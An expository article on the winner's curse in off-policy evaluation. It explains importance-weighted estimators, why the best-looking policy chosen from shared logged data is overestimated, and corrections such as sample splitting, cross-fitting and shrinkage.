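# Winner's Curse and Multiple Comparisons When Selecting Policies from the Same Logged Data

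## Logged data, estimated returns and confidence bounds

The winner's curse is the tendency of the best-looking option in a comparison to look better than it is. It arises when someone estimates the value of several options from noisy data, picks the option with the highest estimate, and treats that estimate as its true value. The problem is common in off-policy evaluation, the branch of statistics and machine learning in which analysts estimate how well a decision rule would perform from records of decisions that a different rule made. Analysts often use one set of records to compare many rules. Each extra comparison raises the chance that some rule gets a high estimate by luck, which statisticians call the multiple comparisons problem.

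For every visit, a hypothetical news portal logs some information about the visitor, the article displayed, and whether the visitor clicked. Its engineers have forty candidate rules for choosing articles but may not try them on live visitors. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the usual reason for such a ban, which is that running a bad rule can be costly or dangerous. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives much the same motive for work on logs in recommendation, medication and budget allocation. The team therefore has to judge the forty rules from the log, but each row shows only how the visitor responded to the article displayed, not how she would have responded to the others.

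### Policies and their values

The simplest version of the problem has one decision per record. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, set it out as a contextual bandit: a context $x$ arrives, the decision maker takes an action $a$ from a finite set, and a reward $r$ between 0 and 1 follows for that action only. Logged data are $n$ such triples $(x_i, a_i, r_i)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each action a probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ in each context; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The logging policy, written $\mu$ here, is the policy that chose the actions in the log. (Other authors call it the behaviour policy or the exploration policy.) The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if the team deployed it:

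$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[\,r\,],\quad\text{with } x \text{ from the population and } a \text{ from } \pi(\cdot\mid x).$$

For the portal, that is the click probability per visit.

Many decisions come in sequences, as when a doctor adjusts a treatment from visit to visit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), a dissertation that much later work builds on, covers this case. A trajectory is the full record of one episode, with its observations, actions and rewards over at most $L$ steps. The return of a trajectory is a single number, typically the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected return. The independent unit of data is now the trajectory rather than the step, so a log of 10,000 steps in episodes of 100 steps contains only 100 independent data points.

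### Importance weighting

The standard repair for the gap in the log is to reweight the rewards that are there:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid x_i)}.$$

If the portal showed sports articles to a type of visitor 10% of the time and the new policy would show them 50% of the time, each such record counts five times. Records of actions that the new policy takes less often than the old one get a weight below one. The estimate is right on average because an action enters the log with probability $\mu(a\mid x)$, which cancels the denominator of its weight and leaves the reward averaged over $\pi$. For a trajectory, the return is multiplied by the product of these ratios over all steps. The probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to the next are the same under both policies, so they cancel and the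 analyst doesn't need to know them.

The estimate is right on average only if the logging probabilities are known. If the log lists a probability of 0.10 for actions that the system took with probability 0.08, the estimate comes out 20% too low, according to the bias formula of Dudík and colleagues. Storing the probability at the moment of each decision avoids this error.

The log also needs full support, meaning that the logging policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Deterministic logging violates this requirement. In a toy example from *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), a site ranks three items in one fixed order, so five of the six possible rankings have no support. Thomas proves that when support fails but rewards are never negative, the expected estimate is at most the true value, so a lower bound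 built on it is conservative.

The analyst must meet the remaining condition, which Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) state in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* as statistical independence between the candidate policy and the data used to evaluate it. A policy that someone wrote down before seeing the log meets this condition, but one that won a comparison on the log does not, however carefully the system stored its probabilities.

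### Three alternatives

Weighted importance sampling divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The result is biased in small samples, but under full support the bias disappears as the log grows. The estimate always stays within the range of the observed rewards.

The doubly robust estimator starts from a fitted model $\hat r(x,a)$ of the expected reward and corrects the model's predictions with the importance-weighted errors it makes on the log:

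$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The doubly robust estimator is unbiased if either the reward model $\hat r$ or the logging probabilities are correct, provided the analyst fits $\hat r$ on separate data. A good reward model also makes the estimator less noisy than plain importance weighting.

Model-based evaluation, also called the direct method, keeps the predictions and drops the correction:

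$$\hat V_{\mathrm{MB}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a).$$

It needs no logging probabilities and has low variance, but any systematic error in the model where $\pi$ acts carries over into the estimate.

Dudík and colleagues compared three of the four estimators on nine public classification datasets. They turned each dataset into a log by picking one label at random per example and hiding whether any other label would have been correct, so they could check the estimates against the true answer. Over 500 repetitions, importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator showed no bias, while a linear model used alone was much more biased. The doubly robust estimator had a smaller overall error than importance weighting. Model-based evaluation is nevertheless common in at least one field. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*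 that reported gains from a data-driven policy, and 53 of them used it.

Weighted importance sampling can overestimate a policy's value, which matters for anyone who wants a cautious estimate. Thomas gives a counterexample in which the new policy earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the log contains only the cases that earn 1. The true value is 0.5, but the weighted estimate converges to 1.

### A running example

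In a simple example, a log holds 10,000 records from a system that chose among ten actions uniformly at random, so every logging probability is 0.1. For every context and action, the reward is 1 with probability 0.10 and 0 otherwise. Every policy therefore has a true value of 0.10, and any difference between two policies' estimates is noise.

A deterministic policy would have taken the logged action on about 1,000 of the records. Those records get weight 10 and all others get weight 0, so the estimate is the number of matching records with reward 1, divided by 1,000. Each record matches and has reward 1 with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected count is 100 and the expected estimate is 0.10, the policy's true value. The standard deviation of the count is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 9.95, which gives the estimate a standard error of 0.00995, or about 0.01. Ten extra clicks by chance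 in a log of 10,000 visits are enough to raise the estimate for a 10% policy to 11%.

The variance formula in Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, splits this noise into two parts. Per record, the randomness of rewards contributes 0.90 and a penalty for importance weighting contributes 0.09, for a total of 0.99. If the team had run the policy on 10,000 visitors instead, the variance per record would have been 0.09 and the standard error 0.003. The estimate from the log therefore has about eleven times the variance of one from a live trial of the same size.

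The amount of information lost depends on how far the evaluated policy departs from the logging policy. If the two are identical, every record has a weight of 1. As the evaluated policy shifts probability towards actions that are less common in the log, a few records get large weights, the rest get small ones, and the estimate depends on fewer and fewer observations. All the calculations below use a log of 10,000 records and a true value of 0.10.

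| Policy evaluated | Weight when the log has its favoured action | Effective sample size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logging policy itself | 1 | 10,000 | 0.003 |
| Favoured action half the time, otherwise uniform | 5.5 | about 3,080 | 0.0056 |
| Favoured action always | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Favoured action always, but the system logged it with probability 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 0.032 |

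The effective sample size in the third column is the number of records, collected by running the policy itself, that would give an estimate of equal precision. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, define it exactly as $n$ times the variance of the estimate from such direct records, divided by the variance of the weighted importance sampling estimate. Nobody can usually compute that ratio, so analysts use an approximation that needs only the weights:

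$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}(w)}\approx\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the deterministic policy the weights have variance 9, and 10,000/(1+9) gives the 1,000 matching records.

Elvira and colleagues strongly criticize this approximation because it ignores the rewards and always lies between 1 and $n$, so it cannot reveal that an estimator's variance is infinite. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also finds it highly unreliable for plain importance sampling when the weights have a heavy tail. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) adopts a partial remedy from earlier work, replacing each weight in the formula with the weight times the absolute reward. In the running example, this lowers the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 100, the number of successes that make up the whole estimate. A low effective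 sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is sound.

Sequences make this much worse because the ratios multiply across steps. Thomas evaluated a policy with a true value of about 0.900 using 500,000 trajectories of up to 100 steps. The trajectories came from a worse policy that moved at random in one of four directions on a small grid. The weighted returns averaged 0.900, as expected from theory, but about 70% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68, although no real return can exceed 1.

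For a harder pair of policies from the same dissertation, one trajectory had a probability of about 0.5 under the new policy and $1.4\times10^{-47}$ under the logging policy. That trajectory accounts for more than half of the estimator's expected value, but no log of feasible size will contain it, so the estimates will almost always be far too low even though the estimator is unbiased.

### A lower confidence bound for one policy

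Since a single estimate can be this noisy, a team deciding whether to deploy a policy usually wants a number that the true value is unlikely to fall below. A one-sided lower confidence bound at level $1-\delta$ is a quantity $L$, computed from the log $D$, such that

$$\Pr\big(V(\pi)\ge L(D)\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The simplest version subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the estimate. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a normal approximation the multiple is 1.645, so in the running example the bound sits about 0.016 below the estimate: an estimate of 0.10 gives a lower bound of 0.084. (Methods that avoid the normal approximation generally need a wider margin.)

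The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. The policy and its unknown true value are fixed, and only the log is random. If the team repeatedly collected new logs and recomputed the bound for the same policy each time, the bound would be at or below the true value in at least 95% of the logs. Thomas gives the example of a researcher whose executive asks for a 95% lower bound on a new policy, and whose calculation returns 0.8. The researcher cannot report that the policy will perform at 0.8 or better with probability 0.95, because the bound from this log is already either below the true value or above it.

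In the running example, the bound fails when it exceeds the true value of 0.10. This happens when the estimate exceeds 0.116, which takes 117 or more successes where 100 are expected. For any given policy, roughly one log in twenty contains that many, so an analyst who chooses the policy before opening the log runs about a one-in-twenty risk of failure. An analyst who opens the log first and chooses the policy with the most successes cannot rely on that figure, because the unusually high success counts that make a bound fail also make its policy more likely to be chosen.

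## Why the best-looking policy is overestimated

### Where the idea comes from

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. In 1971 Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell of the oil company Arco published *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* in the *Journal of Petroleum Technology*. According to *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, an article in the petroleum geology magazine AAPG Explorer, Arco had bought everything it bid on at one lease sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the three were supposed to prevent a repeat. At such a sale, each company estimates the value of a tract, and the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. The winning company's estimate therefore tends to be too high, even if the estimates are right on average. A later paper, *On Competitive Bidding*, modeled this hypothesis formally and found that it holds well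 beyond oil leases.

The bias that affects the winning bidder in an auction also affects an analyst who selects one policy from many. J. Richard Harrison and James March (1984) studied this bias in decision making generally and called the difference between a decision's actual and expected results "postdecision surprise". In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. They proposed a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior estimate of the option's value, which usually lowers the highest estimates.

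An algorithm that optimizes a policy on the log implicitly compares a huge number of candidates, so overestimation can occur even when nobody has listed the options. Bastani and colleagues describe how such an algorithm selects decisions whose predicted quality exceeds their true quality.

### A proof in three steps

Suppose we fix $m$ candidate policies before seeing the log and have an estimator $\hat V$ that is unbiased for each. Let $\pi_*$ be the candidate with the highest true value, and let the winner $\hat\pi$ be the one with the highest estimate. Unlike $\pi_*$, the winner can change from one log to the next.

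1. In every log, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate of the best policy, because the winner has the highest estimate of all: $\hat V(\hat\pi)\ge\hat V(\pi_*)$.
2. Averaging over logs preserves this inequality. Since $\pi_*$ is a fixed policy and the estimator is unbiased, its estimates average out to its true value: $\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\hat\pi)]\ge\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\pi_*)]=V(\pi_*)$.
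3. No candidate has a higher true value than $\pi_*$, so $V(\pi_*)\ge V(\hat\pi)$ in every log and therefore also on average.

Together these steps give

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\hat\pi)]\;\ge\;V(\pi_*)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[V(\hat\pi)].$$

On average, the winner's estimate is at least as high as the value of the best available policy, while the winner's true value is at most that high. Saito and Nomura (2024) prove both inequalities in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) give a shorter proof of the first in *Valuing Winners*. The maximum is a convex function, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the highest estimate is at least as high as the highest of the estimates' averages.

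An estimator that is unbiased for each policy can still overestimate the winner on average. Unbiasedness means that a fixed policy's errors average to zero over all possible logs. But a policy wins mainly in logs where its error is positive, so keeping only the winner's estimate from each log discards most of the negative errors that would have balanced the positive ones.

The proof doesn't require the estimates to be independent or normally distributed, or their errors to be similar in size. The left-hand inequality is an equality only if the best policy has the highest estimate, alone or tied, in practically every log. The right-hand gap is the expected regret, the average value lost by sometimes choosing the wrong policy. The two gaps add up to the average amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its true value.

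### How large the bias gets

The proof gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The size is easiest to calculate when all $m$ candidates have the same true value and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. The winner's estimate is then the true value plus the largest of $m$ random errors, so the bias is the mean of that largest error. If $F$ is the distribution function of a single error, the largest error is below $v$ with probability $F(v)^m$, because all $m$ errors must be below $v$.

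Smith and Winkler tabulated the expected overestimate for up to ten equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard error. Their table, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives 0.56 standard errors for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The same calculation gives 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000.

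A simple formula, $\sqrt{2\ln m}$, gives an upper limit. Write $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$ for the errors, measured in standard errors. For any positive number $t$,

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_j Z_j]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\max_j Z_j}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{j=1}^m\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,tZ_j}\big]\;=\;m\,e^{t^2/2}.$$

The first step uses Jensen's inequality again, and the second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_j Z_j]\le \ln m/t+t/2$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln m}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. This derivation doesn't use independence, so the bound also holds for correlated normal errors.

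The table below applies this to deterministic policies in the running example (true value 0.10, standard error about 0.01), assuming their estimates are independent. The last column gives the probability that an ordinary 95% lower bound for the winner is above the winner's true value.

| Candidates | Bias in standard errors | $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ | Winner's average estimate | Chance that the 95% bound fails |
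|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.106 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.115 | 40% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 2.72 | 0.122 | 87% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.125 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 0.132 | almost 100% |

The best of 100 equally good policies therefore appears to have a click rate of 12.5%. If the portal's existing system has a click rate of 10%, the team would report a 25% relative improvement even though the selected policy is no better.

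The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 to 1,000 roughly doubles it, from 1.54 to 3.24 standard errors. More data reduce the bias because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of records. Saito and Nomura prove a limit of this order on how far the winner's estimate can exceed the best true value when the candidate set is finite. To go from 10 to 1,000 candidates without increasing the bias, the team would need a log about 4.4 times as large.

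### Why the ordinary bound fails

For one fixed policy, the 95% lower bound fails in 5% of logs. With $m$ independent candidates, the probability that it fails for none of them is $0.95^m$. If all candidates have the same true value and the same standard error, the winner is the one with the largest error, and its bound fails whenever any candidate's bound fails. The failure rate is

$$1-0.95^m .$$

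With 14 candidates, the lower bound is already more likely than not to exceed the winner's true value. With 100, the average winner has an estimate of 0.125 and a lower bound of about 0.109, although its true value is 0.10. A team looking for proof of an improvement over 10% would nearly always seem to find it.

Equal candidates are the worst case for this calculation. The winner's bound can fail only if at least one candidate's bound fails, so for independent candidates $1-0.95^m$ is the highest possible rate, whatever their true values. (Bounds at a stricter level for each candidate, as in the Bonferroni correction, bring the rate back down.)

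### What makes the bias larger or smaller

Real candidate sets are rarely collections of equally good and unrelated policies. Four features of the set change the size of the bias.

Policies that make similar choices have correlated estimation errors, which affects how much the winner is overestimated. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner is overestimated on average. If the errors are always the same, the winner's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, so the bias disappears. Negative correlation makes the bias larger than it is with independent errors.

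In the running example, the correlation between the estimates of two deterministic policies is roughly the share of visits on which they pick the same action, because both estimates use the same records for those visits. If every pair of candidates has correlation $\rho$, the bias is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times its value for independent candidates, since the shared error moves all the estimates together without affecting which one wins. If a hundred policies pick unrelated actions, any two agree on about 10% of visits, and the best has an estimated value of 0.124. If they are instead variants of one policy, and any two agree on 90% of visits, the best has an estimated value of only 0.108. Counting candidates can therefore greatly overstate the bias when most of them are near-copies.

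**Gaps in true value.** If one policy is much better than the rest, it wins in almost every log, and the estimate of a policy that always wins is unbiased. Smith and Winkler calculated how fast the bias falls for three options whose true values are equally spaced. Their original figures were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new ones, which show a larger and more persistent bias:

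| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard errors | Bias as first published | Corrected bias | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

If three policies have true click rates of 9%, 10% and 11%, and each estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, the winner's estimate is on average about half a point too high. Berman and colleagues simulated randomized experiments, not logged data, and found that the uncorrected estimate of the winner did best when the treatments differed widely. They recommend a correction when treatments are similar. In off-policy evaluation, standard errors are often large, so a commercially important gap between policies may still be small relative to the standard error.

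**Unequal standard errors.** Choosing the highest estimate favours the policies about which the log contains the least information, because a policy with a noisier estimate can win with a lower true value. Suppose ten policies in the running example have a standard error of 0.01, and an eleventh has a standard error of 0.032 because it favours an action that the system logged with probability 0.01. All eleven have a true value of 0.10. The eleventh would win 9% of the time if each policy had an equal chance, but it actually wins about 30% of the time, with an average estimate of about 0.137 when it does.

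When a few records carry very large weights, the normal approximation underestimates how much the best-looking policy is overestimated. If the system logged a policy's favoured action with probability 0.001, about ten of the 10,000 records match the policy, each with weight 1,000, and each rewarded match adds 0.1 to the estimate. The standard error is 0.1, but the errors are heavily skewed. About 37% of logs contain no rewarded match and give an estimate of zero, while logs with three or four rewarded matches give 0.3 or 0.4. For the best of 100 such policies with independent estimates, the normal formula predicts an average estimate of 0.35. The actual average is about 0.42, more than four times the true value of 0.1.

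### When the worse policy usually wins

Estimates with skewed distributions can distort the choice of policy as well as its estimated value. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a selection method fair if it chooses the better of two policies at least half the time. They show that selection by importance weighting can be unfair even though the estimates are unbiased.

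Their first example has a chain of ten states and trajectories of 200 steps. Going left earns a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the start. Going right earns nothing until the agent reaches the last state, where it earns 10 per step. The logging policy picks each direction with probability 0.5. One candidate policy goes left 99% of the time and the other goes right 99% of the time, so the second is far better. The two candidates are equally close to the logging policy, and by symmetry their importance weights have the same distribution. With 1,000 trajectories, importance weighting still gave the worse policy the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time.

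The better policy earns its reward in long runs of steps to the right, which the logging policy almost never produces. In most logs, the policy's estimated value is therefore far below its true value, even though the estimator is unbiased. Doroudi and colleagues point out that fitting a model, or looking briefly at the data, could easily reveal the pattern that importance weighting fails to capture.

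Varying trajectory lengths cause a similar problem. In another example, the agent lands with equal probability in a chain of 2 steps or one of 80 steps. The policy that does well in the short chain has a value of about 1.4, and the one that does well in the long chain has a value of about 39.5, but their median importance-weighted estimates were 0.98 and 0.01. Long trajectories usually get weights close to zero, so in practice the estimates covered only the short chain. This could matter wherever users can leave early. In an educational game, for example, a policy that drives students away produces short trajectories and may look better as a result.

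Doroudi and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a fair choice between two policies from $n$ trajectories:

$$w^{\max}_1V^{\max}_1+w^{\max}_2V^{\max}_2\;\le\;|V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_2)|\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}},$$

where $w^{\max}$ is a policy's largest possible weight and $V^{\max}$ its largest possible value. In the chain of ten states the largest weight is $1.98^{200}$, or about $2\times10^{59}$, so no feasible log satisfies the condition. It is also very cautious in easy cases. For two deterministic policies in the running example, with weights of at most 10 and values of at most 1, it requires a true difference of about 0.118, which is more than the whole value of either policy. Failing the condition doesn't show that a comparison is unfair, and the analyst can't check it exactly anyway, since it depends on the unknown difference in value.

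### A search over 1,000 trials

Saito and Nomura tested what happens when hyperparameter optimization, an automatic search for good settings of a learning algorithm, selects the policy. Each setting yields a different policy, so the candidates are all the policies the search tries.

Saito and Nomura used simulated data, so they knew every policy's true value. Each context had ten features, there were ten actions, and rewards were 0 or 1. In each trial, the algorithm fitted a reward model to 1,000 training records and turned it into a policy that favoured actions with high predicted rewards. The trial's settings determined the type of model, how it was fitted, and how strongly the policy favoured those actions. Importance weighting on another 1,000 records, the validation set, then gave the policy a score. The search started from the logging policy, ran for 1,000 trials and kept the policy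 with the highest score. It used the tree-structured Parzen estimator, an adaptive method that chooses the next settings based on the scores so far. Saito and Nomura averaged the results over 25 runs and repeated the experiment with three logging policies.

| Logging policy | Validation score during the search | True value of the selected policy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Rose steadily | Rose well above the logging policy |
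| Moderately good | Rose steadily | Stayed about the same |
| Close to optimal | Rose steadily | Fell significantly below the logging policy |

In all three cases the validation score was much higher than the true value. No policy had been trained on the validation records, so the overestimation came from choosing among so many policies on those records. With the near-optimal logging policy, the team would have replaced a good system with a worse one, while the validation score showed a substantial improvement. That logging policy left little room for improvement and rarely took any action other than its most probable one, so candidates that departed from it got large weights and noisy scores. The results were similar with the doubly robust estimator.

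Adaptive search reached higher validation scores than random search, which tries settings without regard to earlier results. But the policies they selected had about the same true values for the first two logging policies, and random search did better for the near-optimal one.

Saito and Nomura explain this by splitting up the regret. Let $\theta_T$ be the setting that the search selects after $T$ trials, $\theta_*$ the setting with the highest true value, and $\hat\theta$ the setting with the highest validation score in the whole search space. For any setting, let $\tau(\theta)=\hat V(\theta)-V(\theta)$ be the amount by which its score overestimates its value. Then

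$$\underbrace{V(\theta_*)-V(\theta_T)}_{\text{regret}}=\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\theta)-\hat V(\theta_T)}_{\text{shortfall in score}}+\underbrace{\tau(\theta_T)-\tau(\theta_*)}_{\text{extra overestimation}}+\underbrace{\hat V(\theta_*)-\hat V(\hat\theta)}_{\text{same for every search}}.$$

A better search algorithm reduces the shortfall in score because it maximizes the score. This lowers the regret only if the extra overestimation rises by less than the shortfall falls. In the running example, the two always change by the same amount because every policy has the same true value. A search that raises the top score from 0.115 to 0.125 reduces the shortfall by 0.01, increases the overestimation by 0.01 and leaves the regret at zero.

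The equation is an identity that holds for any search, so it alone can't show which term was responsible in the experiment. To find out, Saito and Nomura compared how much the two methods overestimated the settings they tried, using the moderately good logging policy. Adaptive search tried settings with a large overestimation more often than random search did. One would expect this, because adaptive search concentrates on regions where earlier scores were high. Some of those scores were high by luck, and similar settings share that luck on the same validation records. The direct evidence comes from one simulated problem, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that problem's details. Saito and Nomura's proposed correction has the search maximize a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate, and also mixes the candidates with the logging policy.

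## Deciding what has to be guaranteed

Before the portal's engineers score any of their forty rules, they need to decide whether they want to choose the best rule, predict how many clicks the chosen rule will get, or show that it beats the current system. A method that works well for one of these aims can work badly for another. If the engineers choose an aim after seeing the scores, they can pick whichever one the winning rule happens to meet.

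### Regret and the two winner's curses

Berman and colleagues separate three quantities that are easy to confuse. As before, $\hat\pi$ is the winner and $\pi_*$ is the candidate with the highest true value.

$$\begin{aligned}\text{selective winner's curse}&=\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\\ \text{global winner's curse}&=\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\pi_*)\\ \text{regret}&=V(\pi_*)-V(\hat\pi)\end{aligned}$$

The selective curse is the amount by which the chosen policy will fall short of its estimate. The global curse compares the same estimate with the value of the best policy available, whether or not the team chose it. Regret doesn't involve the estimate at all, only which policy won. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the estimate and leaves

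$$\text{selective}-\text{global}=V(\pi_*)-V(\hat\pi)=\text{regret}.$$

Suppose policy A has a true click rate of 0.10 and policy B one of 0.11. Three possible logs give:

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Winner | Selective curse | Global curse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.118 | 0.107 | A | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 0.106 | 0.103 | A | 0.006 | −0.004 | 0.010 |
| 0.104 | 0.113 | B | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0 |

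If both estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.01, A is selected in about 24% of logs. The average regret is then 0.0024, the average selective curse is 0.0044, and the average global curse is 0.0020.

In the second log, the winning estimate of 0.106 is lower than the best available value, yet policy A will still perform worse than estimated. Berman and colleagues connect the global curse with tests of a challenger against an existing champion, but a team certifying A for deployment needs a guarantee about A itself. If the current system has a click rate of 0.105, the best candidate does beat it, but deploying A would lower the click rate.

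### Choosing well and reporting well

Subtracting the same correction from every estimate doesn't change which one is highest, so a correction of that kind can't reduce regret. Splitting the log increases it, because the choice then rests on fewer records. For two policies whose true values differ by $\Delta$ and whose estimates have independent normal errors with standard error $s$, the formulas of Berman and colleagues become

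$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]=\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,s}\right)\ \text{with the full log},\qquad \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2s}\right)\ \text{with half of it},$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For policies A and B, choosing on half the log raises the average regret from 0.0024 to 0.0031. The uncorrected estimate is therefore the better guide to which policy to pick, even though it is the wrong number to put in the report.

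Removing the bias also makes the reported number noisier. Suppose two policies are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 0.01. The winner's uncorrected estimate is 0.0056 too high on average, and its root mean squared error, which combines bias and noise, is 0.010. If the team chooses on one half of the log and estimates on the other, the bias disappears but the root mean squared error rises to 0.014. With 100 equally good policies, the uncorrected estimate has the larger error, about 0.025, because its bias is much larger, while the split estimate's error is still 0.014.

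Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The analyst chooses a policy on the first half of the data and estimates its value on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. In the example with two equal policies, this gives an error of about 0.0115. If the analyst chooses a different policy on each half, though, the average isn't an estimate of either policy's value.

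The usual standard error for cross-fitting is also too small when the policies are equally good. If policy A wins in the first half because of a lucky run, and the second half also picks A, the same lucky run inflates the estimate from the first half. Berman and colleagues calculate that the two estimates then have a correlation of $1/\pi$, or 0.32, which makes the true variance 32% larger than the usual formula gives. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 91% of the time.

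### Which method did best

Berman and colleagues compared the corrections on simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, simulating each setting 20,000 times. They measured the true difference between the treatments with Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes.

| Cohen's $d$ | Least bias, chosen treatment's value | Least bias, best treatment's value | Lowest mean squared error | Best interval coverage | Lowest regret |
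|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap correction | Sample splitting | No regret possible |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap correction | Bayesian shrinkage or no correction | Empirical likelihood or hybrid intervals | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction | No correction | No correction |

The bootstrap correction resamples the data many times, measures how much the winner is overestimated in the resamples, and subtracts that amount from the winner's estimate. Bayesian shrinkage, which is Smith and Winkler's remedy, pulls each estimate towards the average of all of them. Empirical likelihood builds an interval without assuming a particular distribution for the outcomes. Hybrid intervals adjust for the treatment having won.

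A second simulation imitated tests on the commercial platform Optimizely, with 5,700 visitors, two to ten variants, and no effect in 82% of the variants. Leaving the estimates uncorrected gave the lowest regret for every number of variants. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few variants, while shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. Empirical likelihood and the hybrid intervals both came close to 95% coverage. (The empirical likelihood method is the paper's own proposal, so an independent comparison would be welcome.)

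The relevant quantity is the gap in standard errors. Cohen's $d$ leaves out the sample size, so the rows of the table don't transfer directly to logged data. The portal's policies A and B differ by one standard error, which corresponds to $d=0.2$ with about 50 participants in the simulations. The middle row therefore applies, even though the log has 10,000 records.

The case for choosing by the uncorrected estimate also depends on how the simulations were designed. Every treatment had the same number of participants and the same noise, so none could be chosen more often just because its estimate was noisier. That can happen with policies evaluated from a log.

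### The best policy may be the hardest to certify

A team that wants proof of an improvement may have to accept a smaller one. Suppose a new rule would change what two groups of visitors see. Changing it for the first group adds 0.015 to the overall click rate, estimated from the log with a standard error of 0.006. For the second group, the gain is 0.003 and the standard error is 0.008.

| Policy | True gain | Standard error | Gain in standard errors | Chance of passing a 5% test |
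|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the first group only | 0.015 | 0.006 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Change both groups | 0.018 | 0.010 | 1.8 | 56% |

Changing both groups is the better policy, but the team is much less likely to be able to show that it is an improvement. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) proves that this conflict is general in its setting. The policy with the best expected test result stays close to the logging policy and makes a small improvement with high confidence. Starting from that policy, along the set of best compromises between expected value and expected test result, any increase in the first lowers the second. The proofs assume that the analyst knows the mean and variance of every possible outcome, but in practice these come from a fitted model.

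### A baseline value or a baseline policy

"Better than the current system" can mean better than a fixed number or better than a policy whose value is uncertain. High-confidence policy improvement, an algorithm by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, compares the candidate with a fixed number. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) object in *CSPI-MT* that this ignores the error in that number when the team has to estimate it. They estimate the difference in value between the two policies directly.

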